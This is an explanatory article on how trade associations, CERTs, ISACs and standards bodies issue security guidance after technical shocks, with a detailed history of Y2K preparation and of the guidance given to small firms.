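# Industry guidance after sudden technical shifts, from Y2K to frontier AI

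## Who issues guidance and how a warning reaches a small organisation

Industry guidance is published advice on how organisations should respond to a risk or a new technology. It is not itself law. Trade associations, professional groups, information-sharing centres, standards committees and public emergency response teams issue it as alerts, checklists, toolkits, codes of practice and standards. Most of it is routine. The work becomes harder after a capability jump, which is a sudden change in what a technology can do, or in what people know about its faults, that makes existing practice out of date. Advice then has to go out before anyone has settled the facts.

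Well-documented cases include the year 2000 problem, in which computers that stored years as two digits might misread 2000 as 1900; the Spectre and Meltdown processor flaws of 2018; the flaw found in 2021 in Log4j, a free logging component used in many other products; and the AI models of 2022 to 2026, above all Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Readers of the guidance range from banks with hundreds of security staff to ten-person firms with none. "Small organisation" here means one with fewer than 250 staff and, usually, no security specialist.

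### Flaws, exploits and patches

A vulnerability, or flaw, is a fault in hardware or software that an attacker could use. Suppose an architects' practice lets staff reach office files from home through a remote-access program, and a flaw makes the program accept any password longer than 200 characters. An exploit is a working method of using the flaw, here a short script that sends a very long password and opens the files. Many flaws never have an exploit, because writing one takes effort and attackers often have easier routes. A patch is an update that removes the fault. Until the supplier has one ready, the practice can use a mitigation, a step that lowers the risk without removing the fault, such as switching off remote access.

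In an embargo, the finder of a flaw and the suppliers agree to keep it secret while the suppliers prepare patches. In practice the embargo ends with the first patch, because a skilled reader can compare the old program with the new one and work out what changed. VulnCheck, a security firm that finds and reports flaws, treats any published patch as public disclosure under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*.

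An asset inventory is an organisation's list of the hardware and software it runs. A firm that does not know it has the remote-access program will ignore every warning about it. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre puts the inventory first in its advice on patching: "You cannot patch systems that you do not know exist."

### The bodies, their money and their powers

A trade association is a membership body for firms in one line of business. Members pay subscriptions and expect lobbying as well as advice. The American Chemistry Council, listed in the National Council of ISACs' *Member ISACs*, represents more than 190 companies and also runs ChemITC, a forum for sharing information on IT and security. An association can set conditions of membership and expel a firm that breaks them, though it then loses that firm's subscription. It has no such power over firms that never joined.

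A computer emergency response team (CERT) collects reports of security flaws and issues advisories, usually with public funding. The first was the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University. The US Defense Department was funding it when *CERT will publicize all new security vulnerabilities within 45 days* (Menke, 2000) reported on its disclosure rules. CERT/CC cannot make a supplier write a patch or a customer install one, so it relies on publication to influence them.

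The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) can give orders only to "the federal civilian executive branch," the CISA official Chris Butera told reporters, according to AFCEA's *CISA Issues Binding Directive on Security Updates to Federal Agencies*. In June 2026 CISA issued a directive that requires federal agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly, and it offered the method to everyone else as a practical tool (CISA, 2026). The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) likewise advises private firms but cannot give them orders.

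An information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) shares security warnings within one sector. According to HSToday, a homeland security news site, the model dates from a 1998 presidential directive that told US agencies to encourage industries to set up such centres, and the first opened in 1999. MITRE (2017), a non-profit research organisation, described ISACs as private non-profit bodies typically funded by member fees. Some have a trade association as their parent organisation. According to the State of Wyoming, the leading national water associations and research foundations established WaterISAC in 2002, in coordination with the federal environmental regulator. An ISAC cannot make its members install security patches, though it can require them to keep information confidential.

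The Multi-State ISAC, which serves US state and local governments, is a recent test of how fees affect small members. Federal money kept its membership free for more than 20 years. That funding was due to end on 30 September 2025, and the Center for Internet Security's *MS-ISAC Membership FAQ* presented fees as the only way to keep the services going. Cybersecurity Dive put the lowest annual fee, for bodies with budgets under $25 million, at $1,495. Eight months after the cut, it reported 5,618 member organisations, down from 18,574 when the funding ended. Tight state budgets and short notice explain part of the fall, and Kentucky left because it judged the membership poor value. Even so, a fee that would be trivial for a bank was enough to take thousands of towns, school districts and library systems off the mailing list.

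Standards bodies write agreed technical documents by committee. BSI in the UK and the international body ISO earn much of their income from membership fees and document sales. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a federal agency and publishes for free. ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, also publishes for free but charges its members. None of them can compel a private firm to follow a standard, but a law or a contract can. Many small suppliers first encounter a standard in a customer's contract.

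### What they publish

CISA's *Cybersecurity Alerts & Advisories* defines an alert as a concise summary of a topic, such as a supplier's newly published mitigations, and an advisory as an in-depth report on one issue, often covering attackers' methods and the traces they leave. Other bodies use the words more loosely. The times and lengths below are rough norms.

| Document | Usual time to publish | Usual length | Authority |
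|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | Hours to days | A page or so | None; it draws attention |
| Advisory | Days to weeks | A few pages to several dozen | None, though it carries the issuer's reputation |
| Checklist or toolkit | Weeks to months | One page to a few dozen | None, unless a customer or insurer asks for it |
| Code of practice | Months to two years | Ten to fifty pages | Voluntary; a regulator may treat it as the mark of good practice |
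| Formal standard | Two to four years | Tens to hundreds of pages | Voluntary until a law or contract adopts it |

Guidance gains authority through consultation, which takes time. In the first week after a capability jump, an organisation therefore has only the least authoritative documents.

A document published quickly can also be useless because it contains too much. From early 2004 CISA published a weekly bulletin of newly disclosed flaws with severity scores and short descriptions. In September 2026 it announced that it would stop, because it was moving from ranking flaws by severity to ranking them by risk (Geller, 2026, *CISA ends weekly vulnerability roundups as part of shift to prioritization approach*). A complete list of flaws helps readers who have time to sort it, which a ten-person firm does not have.

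### One warning, from finder to firm

In the case of the remote-access program and the architects, an independent researcher who found the password fault would have no obligation to report it. A researcher who did report it would also choose how long to wait before making it public. VulnCheck, for example, gives a supplier 120 days, or 7 if it determines that attackers are already using the flaw, and grants no extensions.

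The supplier has to reproduce the fault, write a patch and check that the patch breaks nothing else. It may not respond, or may dispute that the fault matters. If the faulty code is inside other companies' products, each of those companies has to repeat the work, and their customers have to wait until the slowest one finishes.

A researcher who gets no reply from a supplier can turn to a coordinating CERT, such as CERT/CC. CERT/CC checks the report and may decline it even if it is valid. Its *An Overview of the Coordination Process* lists low severity and lack of staff time among the reasons. If CERT/CC accepts the report, it contacts the supplier and plans to publish after 45 days, whether or not a patch is available. The 45 days start at the first attempt to reach the supplier according to the overview, but at the initial report according to CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*.

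The 45-day deadline was contentious from the start. Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told Government Technology that waiting for a supplier's fix helps criminals, because "the bad guys don't need 45 days". CERT/CC replies that the deadline is already hard for a large supplier to meet, so a shorter one would not produce patches sooner, and that researchers who see no prospect of responsible disclosure tend to publish on their own to force the supplier to act. The central question is whether anyone is exploiting the flaw during the wait. CERT/CC expects to publish early when it has evidence of exploitation, which addresses much of Paller's objection, but not the case where attackers are exploiting a flaw and nobody has noticed.

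Before publication, CERT/CC shares details with those it trusts who can help solve the problem: suppliers, outside experts, its sponsors, and critical infrastructure sites that it believes are at risk. The architects belong to none of these groups, so the earliest they can be warned is the day of publication, when attackers can read the same notice.

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list gives each flaw a unique number, so that a supplier and an IT provider reading a published warning can be sure they mean the same fault. MITRE runs the list under a contract with CISA, and for about a day in 2025 its funding seemed likely to lapse. CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026) reported a new contract with no imminent expiry date.

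The warning then goes to the sector body, if the firm has one. Its staff pick out the warnings that matter to members and rewrite them in the sector's own terms. Members also report what they see on their own networks, and the law affects how freely they do so. In the United States, firms that share threat data have had protection from lawsuits, but DiMolfetta (2026), in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, reported in November that a stopgap measure kept it in place only until 11 December. Banks, utilities and other industries wanted it extended through 2035.

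The architects, however, probably do not read their trade association's security bulletin. They ask a bank, accountant, IT provider, large customer or local adviser, and guidance reaches a small organisation through these intermediaries. The *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), a random-probability survey for the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), found that 24% of firms with one to nine employees had sought security advice from an outside IT or security provider in the past year, compared with 39% of firms with 10 to 49 employees. Only 1% of all businesses named the NCSC as a source, although most respondents answered from memory, which understates the reach of official material. One chief executive of a small business said that the IT provider "has the final say in control", while the owner of a still smaller firm had asked their grandchildren for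 advice.

An IT provider can remove almost all the delay by installing the patch overnight. It can also add delay, since one provider may have two engineers for a hundred clients, and the architects' contract may cover repairs but not updates. Providers also sell services, so they can respond to a warning about one setting by quoting for a new system.

If the provider does nothing, whoever looks after the practice's computers has to recognise the product's name, believe the message and interrupt people's work to install the update. Smaller businesses told DSIT's interviewers that official guidance sometimes assumed larger systems than theirs, and they asked for simple step-by-step instructions. Bigger organisations also struggle to install updates. Tenable, which sells flaw-scanning tools, cites Verizon's annual breach report as finding that the share of flaws fully fixed fell in 2025, from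 38% the year before.

### Three tests for guidance

Guidance is timely if it arrives early enough to use. The measure compares the number of days from public disclosure to the first usable advice with the number of days from disclosure to harm. Usable advice identifies the affected products, or explains how to find them, and describes an action that a non-specialist can carry out or hand to a provider. If such advice appears on day 2 and attacks begin on day 10, a firm has eight days to act, which is enough for an automatic update but not for a provider who visits monthly. When attackers have the exploit before disclosure, the harm has already begun, and timeliness depends on how far it spreads before the advice arrives.

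Proportionate guidance costs an organisation of a given size less than the risk it removes. The cost includes staff hours, fees and lost trading time as well as software, and the risk is the chance of harm multiplied by its size. DSIT's figures show that this standard is hard to meet for small firms. In the 12 months before the survey, 46% of businesses with 10 to 49 employees noticed a breach or attack. Among micro and small businesses that had one, the worst incident cost nothing at the median and £4,000 at the 95th percentile. Roughly 2.3% of small businesses a year (46% times 5%) therefore lose £4,000 or more. Advice that costs £1,000 a year and prevents all such losses pays for itself only if they average about £43,000 or more.

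That calculation understates the case for the advice in some respects. DSIT concedes that a survey of its size captures rare, very expensive incidents poorly, and the figures leave out harm to a firm's customers. They also come from late 2025, and a capability jump can change the odds within weeks. Still, advice that asks every small firm to do everything will usually fail the test, so it is important to ask for less. CISA found that only 1% of federal agencies' flaws needed a patch within three days under its 2026 directive, and that more than 60% could wait for the next system update.

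Adoption is the share of the intended organisations that carried out the advice, rather than just hearing of it or downloading it. When DSIT's interviewers read out a list of government guidance and campaigns, 58% of businesses recalled at least one, up from 38% a year earlier. Only 38% of those businesses, or about 22% of all businesses, said they had changed something as a result. The share of aware businesses that had done nothing rose from 39% to 46% over the same year, so the extra publicity reached many firms that did not act on it.

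Self-reported changes can overstate or understate the effect of guidance. A firm may count a new antivirus subscription as a response to advice to do something else. It may also follow advice it has never heard of because its IT provider set up its systems that way. DSIT found that 24% of businesses reported having controls in all five areas of Cyber Essentials, the UK's basic security scheme, while 17% recognised the scheme's name.

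## Preparing for the year 2000: definitions, toolkits and legal cover, 1996 to 1999

Programmers knew about the year 2000 problem long before any standards body or trade association gave advice on it. In *The Millennium Bug*, Anderson (1999) recalled that Cambridge University, where he taught computer security, had taught its computer science students about the problem since the mid-1970s. In 1986 he worked for a bank that was installing accounting software with two-digit years. His manager warned that the software would start to fail in 1999, but the board had already approved the project and would not hear objections. The manager resigned in February 1987.

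Managers elsewhere took up the warning in the mid-1990s. Congress held its first hearing on the problem in April 1996, according to *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000), a review by the US General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. The deadline was then less than four years away and could not be extended.

### The date fault and its two main repairs

Many older programs stored a year as two digits to save space and treated every year as 19xx. Suppose a customer opens a savings account in 1998 with £1,000 at 5% simple interest a year. In 2000 the bank's program calculates the account's age by subtracting the opening year from the current year. With four digits, 2000 − 1998 = 2 years, and the interest is £100. With two digits, 00 − 98 = −98 years, so the interest is −£4,900 and the customer appears to owe the bank £3,900. A program that ignores the minus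 sign pays 98 years of interest instead.

Trouble could start well before 1 January 2000, because many programs handled future dates. Anderson's manager expected the bank's 180-day deposits to fail 180 days early, followed by the 90-day deposits. The head of the federal effort told reporters that the US Social Security Administration had run into the fault in 1989 while making long-range calculations (White House, *Press Briefing by John Koskinen*, 1998). Two related faults added to the work. Some programs used 99 or 00 as codes, for example to mark the end of a file, and others never treated a century year as a leap year, which was right for 1900 but wrong for 2000.

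The thorough repair was to store years as four digits, which meant widening the date in every stored record and changing every program that read those records, often at the same time. The cheaper repair was windowing, which left the stored data alone and added a rule with a pivot year to the program. With a pivot of 50, the program reads 51 to 99 as 1951 to 1999 and 00 to 50 as 2000 to 2050. It then reads 98 as 1998 and 00 as 2000, and correctly calculates that the savings account is two years old.

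Windowing only works for dates that fit within a single hundred-year span. A pension system with a pivot of 50 would read a birth year of 1948 as 2048, so its programmers might choose a pivot of 20. If a mortgage system with a pivot of 50 sends it a final payment year of 30, meaning 2030, the pension system reads it as 1930. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem warned of such mismatches in *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), and of trouble as the pivot year approaches.

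Neither repair is hard to understand. Koskinen called the fix "relatively straightforward" but the problem a management challenge, because a large organisation had to find the dates in millions of lines of code. After each correction it had to check the program, the application, the links to its other systems and the links to every outside organisation it exchanged data with, in that order.

### One wording for buyers and suppliers

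A firm could repair the programs it had written, but it depended on suppliers for the rest and had to ask them whether their products would work. "Compliant" had no agreed meaning. One supplier might mean that a product accepted dates after 1999, and another that it also handled 29 February 2000. A buyer might therefore be unable to compare the assurances it collected.

The British Standards Institution (BSI) responded with a short document, numbered DISC PD 2000-1. Under the British Standards Institution's *A Definition of Year 2000 Conformity Requirements*, a product conforms if dates before, during and after 2000 affect neither its performance nor its functions. Four rules spell this out:

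1. No current date may interrupt the product's operation.
2. Functions that use dates must behave consistently for dates before, during and after 2000.
3. Wherever a product stores a date or passes it on, the century must be explicit or must follow from an unambiguous rule.
4. The product must recognise 2000 as a leap year.

The notes to the second rule ban special codes such as 99 for "end of file". The third rule allows both four-digit years and windowing, with a pivot of 50 as the example in its notes. Different sets of dates may have different pivots, but the same pivot must apply to a given date wherever it is used. A supplier could therefore conform without the expensive conversion to four-digit years, which made the definition much easier to accept.

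Eight organisations drafted the wording: the telecoms company BT, the computer maker ICL, the consultancy Cap Gemini, the accountants Coopers & Lybrand, the law firm Halberstam Elias, National Westminster Bank, the National Health Service and CCTA, the government's computing agency. The drafters were therefore mainly big buyers and big suppliers. The Federation of Small Businesses is listed as a supporter, alongside Barclays, IBM and Tesco, but no small firm or small-business body helped draft the wording.

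Although BSI relies on document sales, it let anyone copy this one if they reproduced the text in full and gave the source and reference number. Few features of the document did more for small organisations, because a shopkeeper writing to a till supplier could use the same definition that a bank put into a contract.

The definition included no test procedure, and it left buyers to decide what range of dates a product had to handle. BSI told buyers to distinguish between a supplier's claim of conformity and its ability to demonstrate it. A large bank could demand test results, but a small firm usually had to accept the claim. The drafters disclaimed liability for any loss from relying on their wording and recommended that anyone signing a contract take legal advice.

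A definition describes the result but not how an organisation should reach it. The British Standards Institution (BSI) covered the management of the work in a companion document, PD 2000-2, *A code of practice for Year 2000 management* (1997). BSI published it on 1 April 1997, 33 months before the deadline, and withdrew it in January 2005. Early publication mattered more for the code than for the definition, because in 1999 a firm could still adopt a contract clause but could no longer plan a three-year programme.

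### The GAO guides

GAO wrote the most detailed advice in the United States, for federal agencies. It published drafts for comment, so agencies could start work before the text was final. The last column below counts the full months between the month of final publication and January 2000.

| Guide | Draft | Final | Months left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment | February 1997 | September 1997 | 27 |
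| Business continuity and contingency planning | March 1998 | August 1998 | 16 |
| Testing | June 1998 | November 1998 | 13 |
| Day one planning and operations | – | October 1999 | 2 |

GAO's assessment guide, *Year 2000 Computing Crisis* (1997), divides the work into five phases. In the awareness phase, managers learn what is at stake and appoint someone to run the programme. In the assessment phase, staff list every system, link each to the part of the business that needs it, and rank them for repair. Renovation means converting, replacing or scrapping systems, validation means testing them, and implementation means putting the repaired versions into use.

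Ranking systems kept the cost in proportion to the risk. GAO assumed that some agencies would lack the time, money or skill to fix everything, so it told agencies to separate the systems they must fix from those they should fix and those that could wait. The list had to include equipment that computer departments often overlooked, such as telephone exchanges and building controls. According to the Senate committee, many firms and public agencies discovered during this work that their asset inventories were inaccurate or did not exist.

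GAO wanted renovation finished by mid-1998, which would leave about 18 months for testing and installation. By the end of August 1997, only 12 of the 24 main departments and agencies had reported completing the assessment phase. The other 12 accounted for about 70% of the expected federal cost. The draft testing guide appeared in June 1998, just as agencies on schedule were due to begin testing. The final version came five months later, so those agencies had to rely on the draft.

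GAO's testing guide covered setting up a test environment, then testing single programs, groups of programs and whole systems, and finally "end-to-end" testing. Koskinen explained end-to-end testing with the case of a pensioner. The test had to follow a new claimant from registering at a local office through the processing of the claim, and continue after the cheque was written until it cleared at the bank.

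Adoption of the guidance inside government was very high. Federal agencies reported 21% of their mission-critical systems as compliant in May 1997 and 99.9% in December 1999. GAO wrote that agencies had universally accepted and implemented guidance from itself, the White House budget office and the federal council of chief information officers, though some of that guidance was its own. Oversight also pushed agencies to comply. From May 1997 the budget office required quarterly progress reports, and a House subcommittee graded agencies on public report cards. The Department of Energy credited such visible scores with getting senior managers' attention.

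A private firm could download the assessment guide but faced no such pressure. The guide was also far too demanding for a small firm. Its first two phases alone contain 25 processes, including setting up an executive council and a programme office and planning a dedicated test facility. GAO did not intend it for small firms, and campaigns for them ran separately.

### Sector groups and their readiness reports

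President Clinton set up the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion in February 1998 and put Koskinen in charge. It had one senior representative from each executive department and reported directly to the president, according to Washington Technology's *Year 2000 Council Gets Thumbs-Up from Industry* (1998). The council could coordinate federal agencies but could not order private companies to make repairs.

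The council worked through economic sectors, as GAO had recommended in April 1998. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem counted more than 20 sector working groups, and GAO counted more than 25, with more than 250 outside organisations as partners. A federal agency chaired each group, and trade associations took part. The Department of Energy, for example, worked with the North American Electric Reliability Council on power and with the American Petroleum Institute on oil, while the Securities and Exchange Commission worked with the Securities Industry Association.

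The arrangement gave the association a route to the White House through the agency, and gave the agency information it lacked about the state of thousands of companies' computers. The association had its members' trust, and could survey them and report the combined results without naming the weakest companies. The Energy Department said its partnership on electricity helped it follow the industry's progress and deal with firms' worries about privacy and competition. The council issued statements on the electric power industry in January 1999, on oil and gas in February and on communications in March.

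Sectors also examined each other. Banks depend on telephone lines, and telephone companies depend on electricity, so a firm whose own systems were ready could still stop working. The telecommunications industry assessed the readiness of the power industry, the banks assessed telecommunications, and the power industry assessed both as possible sources of failure. The committee found that these published readiness reports made it clear that no sector could protect itself alone. Customers in another industry also have less reason to soften their assessment of a supplier than the supplier's own association does.

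On 13 July 1998 the securities industry's association began a trial run for "street-wide" tests planned for the following spring. In those tests, financial firms would exchange data to see whether their repaired systems still worked together. Such tests catch mismatched pivot years, which a firm testing alone will miss.

Most published reports of Year 2000 progress relied on companies' own accounts. In February 1999, the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem noted in *Investigating The Impact of the Year 2000 Problem* that surveys were the most widely used measure of progress and that many sponsors had withheld the results from the public and the committee.

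Britain used a stricter method for its most important services. The government sponsored a company, Action 2000, whose National Infrastructure Forum grew to about 350 organisations in 25 sectors. According to the National Audit Office's *The Millennium Threat* (1999), Action 2000 named a body for each essential service to commission independent assessments against common standards and publish the results as colour ratings. On 21 October 1999 only two of the 25 sectors in Great Britain still had a partly amber rating, meaning some risk of material disruption with a plan to correct it. The ratings were more believable than self-reports, but the assessments cost money and covered only essential services, which left out most small businesses.

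### Why lawyers advised silence

Sector groups were useful only if companies disclosed what they had found, and lawyers had good reasons to stop them. If a supplier wrongly told a customer that its product was compliant, anyone who relied on the answer could bring a claim. If it admitted the product was not compliant, it would lose sales, and a customer's lawyer could use the admission in court if the product later failed. Silence was usually safest for the supplier, but it left the customer to test the product or guess. FindLaw's *Y2K Disclosures Can Be Protected from Suit* describes how these enquiries worried companies' legal advisers, and the President's Council later reported that legal considerations had kept companies from saying anything about their own readiness.

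Competition law was a second obstacle, because rival firms that pool information about their suppliers can appear to be starting a boycott or agreeing on prices. The Securities Industry Association, which had nearly 800 member firms, asked the government for advance clearance to survey about 35 key software and data suppliers on its members' behalf and to let members share their own test results. The association argued that no firm had the staff to test every product it used, and that a single questionnaire would spare suppliers from answering the same questions hundreds of times.

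The Department of Justice's *Response To Securities Industry Association's Request For Business Review Letter* (1998) cleared the association's plan on 1 July. Members could exchange factual test results but not prices, and the association could not recommend for or against any supplier. Each firm had to make its own buying decisions. These conditions made the advice legally safer but less useful to a small broker who wanted to know which product to buy. In August the department cleared a similar plan from the National Association of Manufacturers (*Justice Department Approves Plan by National Association of Manufacturers*, 1998). Such letters stated only the department's current intentions about one association's proposal, and the department reserved the right to sue later.

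### The disclosure act of October 1998

Clinton proposed legislation in July 1998 and signed the U.S. Congress' *Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act* (1998) on 19 October. The act left companies responsible for products that failed but made it harder to sue them successfully over false statements about those products. Suppose a maker of hospital pumps tests a model honestly but carelessly and says it will work after 1999, and the pump then stops. To win a suit over the statement, the hospital has to prove more than carelessness. It needs clear and convincing evidence that the maker knew the statement was false, meant to deceive or was reckless about the truth. The hospital can still sue over the broken pump under its contract or warranty.

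A company could get further protection by putting a statement in writing and labelling it a "year 2000 readiness disclosure". An opponent in a private lawsuit then generally could not use the document to prove that its contents were true. This helped protect companies that honestly said they were not ready. Courts could lift the protection in cases of bad faith or fraud.

The clause on repeating other people's statements mattered most to trade associations. An association that passed on a member's claim was not liable for errors in it if the association did not know the claim was false, did not mean to deceive, and added a notice that it had not checked the claim or that the information came from a named source. Associations could therefore collect hundreds of suppliers' statements on a website without testing the products. In *Statement on Signing the Year 2000 Information and Readiness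 Disclosure Act*, Clinton (1998) urged them to do this and to share the results with the many small businesses and local governments that were only beginning to prepare.

Federal agencies could also run special surveys, or ask a willing private body to run them. The answers were exempt from freedom of information requests and could not be used in civil lawsuits. This let respondents be frank, but it also kept individual answers from the customers who most wanted them.

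Until July 2001, the act exempted cooperation from competition law if its only purpose was to correct or avoid year 2000 failures. Boycotts, price-fixing and the division of markets remained illegal. The act's protection for mistaken statements did not cover sales claims made to consumers, so a shop could not rely on it when advertising a computer. These exclusions helped to make the bill acceptable. According to FindLaw, Congress passed over more sweeping proposals to reform liability in favour of this modest one, and the trial lawyers' association supported the administration's original version.

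Congress passed the act within about three months of the president's proposal, which was quick by its own standards but late for the repair work. GAO had wanted agencies to finish renovating their systems by mid-1998, and a firm needs to know whether a supplier's product works before deciding to repair or replace it. To recover some of the lost time, Congress let companies label statements from as far back as January 1996 as readiness disclosures if they notified the recipients within 45 days.

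People involved disagreed about how much the act changed. The President's Council believed that the act had made more disclosure possible. Several large telephone companies offered to share information with smaller ones that contacted them, and electricity industry leaders held regional conferences where local distributors discussed faults and test methods. But Representative Stephen Horn told a hearing of the House Government Reform Committee (1999) in March that some companies still refused to share critical information for fear of lawsuits. The February 1999 Senate report also described disclosures as bare-bones. Besides litigation, it cited loss of competitive advantage, a commercial motive for silence that a change in liability law would not remove. The evidence on both sides is testimony and examples, with no count of disclosures before and after the act.

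### What the associations achieved and whom they missed

In its final report, the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem called trade associations "instrumental" in setting industry practice standards and sharing the results of compliance work. It argued that the deadline was too short for top-down regulation, except in closely supervised industries such as finance. Information about readiness also went out of date as soon as anyone published it, so a static rulebook would have helped little. Associations put advice for their members on websites, and late starters could copy methods that others had already tried. Associations also tracked progress, which gave each firm a reason not to finish last.

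This judgement is plausible, but the committee was hardly neutral. Its leaders had introduced the disclosure act, and it had spent nearly two years urging industry to cooperate. It also did not compare firms that belonged to associations with similar firms that did not belong.

The closest thing to such a comparison comes from the chemical industry, where a computer failure could release something toxic. A process safety centre at Texas A&M University surveyed chemical firms with 200 or fewer employees in New Jersey, Kansas, California and Texas. EHS Today, a workplace safety magazine, reported that 86.5% were not prepared for the date change and 85.6% had not coordinated emergency plans with local officials. Most of the firms belonged to no trade association, and 79% said that nobody had surveyed them about year 2000 readiness before. The sector reports, which relied largely on associations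 for their data, could not have included them. The Senate committee also cited small chemical producers as its example of an industry outside close regulation, so neither associations nor regulators reached them reliably.

Joe Mayhew of the Chemical Manufacturers Association found the same survey reassuring. He said the researchers had told the association that its own members were in good shape, and that between 30% and 40% of respondents had no systems that the date could affect. If so, at least 16.5% of the firms were counted as "not prepared" although they had nothing to fix, and the share with a real gap was at most 60% to 70%, which would still be a large majority. Mayhew added that the rest had plans to be ready by the end of the year, but plans are weaker evidence of readiness than finished repairs. The associations may not be the reason their members did well, since firms organised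 enough to join one may also be organised enough to check their computers.

Hospitals and doctors' surgeries needed to know which models of medical equipment would fail, and each manufacturer had the answer for its own products. Anderson quotes a paper in which the UK's Medical Devices Agency, the government body responsible for the safety of such equipment, said it would be "irresponsible to set up any sort of general clearing house" for this information. The agency could not verify claims about the many models and variants, and did not want to spread unverified ones. Anderson calls this a "shocking evasion of responsibility".

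The agency's concern about variants was reasonable, since two devices with the same name can contain different chips, and a device wrongly marked compliant on an official list could harm a patient. But its refusal to publish left every hospital to collect the same unverified claims itself. The US Food and Drug Administration, working with the Department of Veterans Affairs, instead ran a clearing house that listed devices and linked to the manufacturers' own statements. The clearing house received about 317,000 enquiries between April 1998 and September 1999.

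Equipment owners' reports could be unreliable too. When Cambridge University asked its departments to check their systems, one listed the same model of spectrophotometer, a laboratory instrument that measures light, as both "compliant" and "awaiting phone call from manufacturer" on a single page. But Anderson attributed the great majority of the errors to opportunism. Some departments reported that certain models of personal computer needed only a date reset in January, while others listed the same models for replacement, and one department asked for a new microwave oven for its staffroom.

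## Small firms and the year 2000: what they did and what happened

Most small American firms knew about the year 2000 problem long before they did anything about it. In late April 1998, 20 months before the deadline, Gallup telephoned 500 small employers for the National Federation of Independent Business (NFIB), the country's largest small-business association. Half had one to nine employees and half had 10 to 99, and the sampling error was 4.4 percentage points. William Dennis, an NFIB researcher, published the results in May and presented them to senators in October. The full report is in the record of that hearing, the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Small Businesses to Global Corporations* (1999).

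Dennis treated a firm as exposed if it used a computer, had other equipment that ran on a timer or microchip, or sold such equipment. By this definition, 82% of small employers, or about 4.75 million firms, were exposed. Exposure meant only that a fault was possible. Dennis also found that about a fifth of small employers had acted or started to, another fifth planned to act before 2000, two-fifths knew of the problem but planned nothing, and the last fifth had not heard of it.

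### Why owners who knew did nothing

Owners who called themselves "very aware" of the problem were no more likely than others to think it serious. About 70% of those who knew of it thought it not very or not at all serious for their own firm. Their estimates of the damage help explain why. Owners of exposed firms expected to lose an average of 24% of their sales or production while the equipment was down, but 40% expected to lose less than 1%. Dennis calculated that a firm with annual sales of $750,000 would lose about $3,600 if the repair took a week.

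About 7% of exposed owners said they would lose more than 90% of their sales or production. From this, Dennis estimated that in the worst case 330,000 firms would shut until their machines were fixed. That is about 7% of all 4.75 million exposed firms, so it must include owners who had acted or planned to, although Dennis told the senators that these were firms whose owners planned no action. Among the most dependent owners, about a quarter had acted and another 40% planned to, though the sample contained only 52 of them. Senator Robert Bennett, the committee's chairman, had opened the hearing by warning that more than 700,000 small firms were at risk of closing or being severely crippled.

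Dennis advised campaigners to focus less on general awareness and more on the "consequences of inaction", which information had to address "if it is to stimulate action". But for many firms those consequences were small. Among owners who had already acted, the most common answer, from 34%, was that the problem was "not at all serious" for them, and Dennis suggested that they had found this out by acting. Of the same group, 29% had spent nothing and another 27% had spent less than $1,000. Asking owners to spend an afternoon checking would have fitted these results better than warning them that their firms could close.

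Gallup repeated the survey late in 1998. By then almost 2 million firms had acted, nearly 900,000 of them within the year, and only 5% had not heard of the problem, according to *Small Businesses Ignore Y2K at Their Own Peril*, an article in the business computing magazine ESJ. The article gives the 2 million as 41% of small firms. That fits the 4.75 million exposed firms, but 2 million is only about a third of all small employers. The April survey also produced a figure of 41%, but that was the share of all small employers who had acted or said they would. In April 1999 the NFIB found that 28% of exposed small firms still planned to do nothing.

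Some of this inaction was sensible. In the second survey, 89% of firms said their most critical software was less than two years old, and Dennis thought ordinary upgrades had already removed many of the faults.

### Toolkits, county offices and banks

The President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion tried to reach small firms through offices they might already know. In October 1998 it held a National Y2K Action Week, with hundreds of local events. According to the February 1999 report of the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, the outlets included 935 small business development centres, 400 manufacturing extension offices and the Department of Agriculture's 3,100 county extension offices, which normally advise farmers. The department distributed 5,000 toolkits containing fact sheets on making an action plan and on embedded systems (the chips inside equipment such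 as alarms and machine controllers), a press release template and recorded public announcements. Much of the kit was therefore for publicising a problem that most owners had already heard about.

The standards agency NIST offered something more practical. Its Manufacturing Extension Partnership, a network of advisers to small manufacturers, wrote a software tool called Conversion 2000, which took a firm through four phases:

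1. List the hardware, software and embedded systems.
2. Rate how critical each one is to the business, and add a confidence rating.
3. Plan how to carry on if a system fails.
4. Plan and manage the repairs.

Suppose a joinery firm lists 40 items and finds that only two of them, the payroll program and the controller on its main saw, could stop it working. It can write pay cheques by hand for a month, so it deals with the saw first. The tool repaired nothing, but it gave a firm a short list of what to fix, and it required far less work than GAO's guide for federal agencies. The paperwork also helped a firm apply for a loan backed by the Small Business Administration (SBA), the federal agency for small firms.

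Maine tried delivering the tool in person. Rod Rodrigue, who ran the state's branch of the partnership, told the October hearing that his staff had decided to call all 2,500 of the state's manufacturers and expected 500 to 600 to need help. Apathy was common, but it faded once a firm had completed its inventory. Owners then struggled to move from knowing about the problem to repairing it, and the advisers helped most at that stage. The advisers had worked with about 50 companies and expected the money to run out at 100 or 120, roughly a fifth of the firms that needed help.

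In March 1999 NIST put an upgraded version of the tool into a free Y2K Jumpstart Kit, with a quick-start guide, a longer user's guide and a self-assessment checklist. NIST's *New Kit Helps Small Businesses Get a Jump on Y2K Bug* announced that firms could download the kit or get it from extension and SBA offices, and that a help centre would answer questions from 8 a.m. to 8 p.m. on weekdays. Firms then had nine months left, which was enough time to replace a computer but not much to rewrite custom software. The kit also did not quite match what owners had asked for in the first NFIB survey. They wanted a general description of the problem and specific remedies for the most common faults, and few were interested in a detailed checklist.

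Dennis told the senators that small business owners did not find government particularly credible. Research for the SBA in 1994 had found that they trusted suppliers, business associates and the trade associations for their own line of business, which knew what equipment members used. Dennis wanted Washington to be a "village nag," pressing those groups to press their members and customers.

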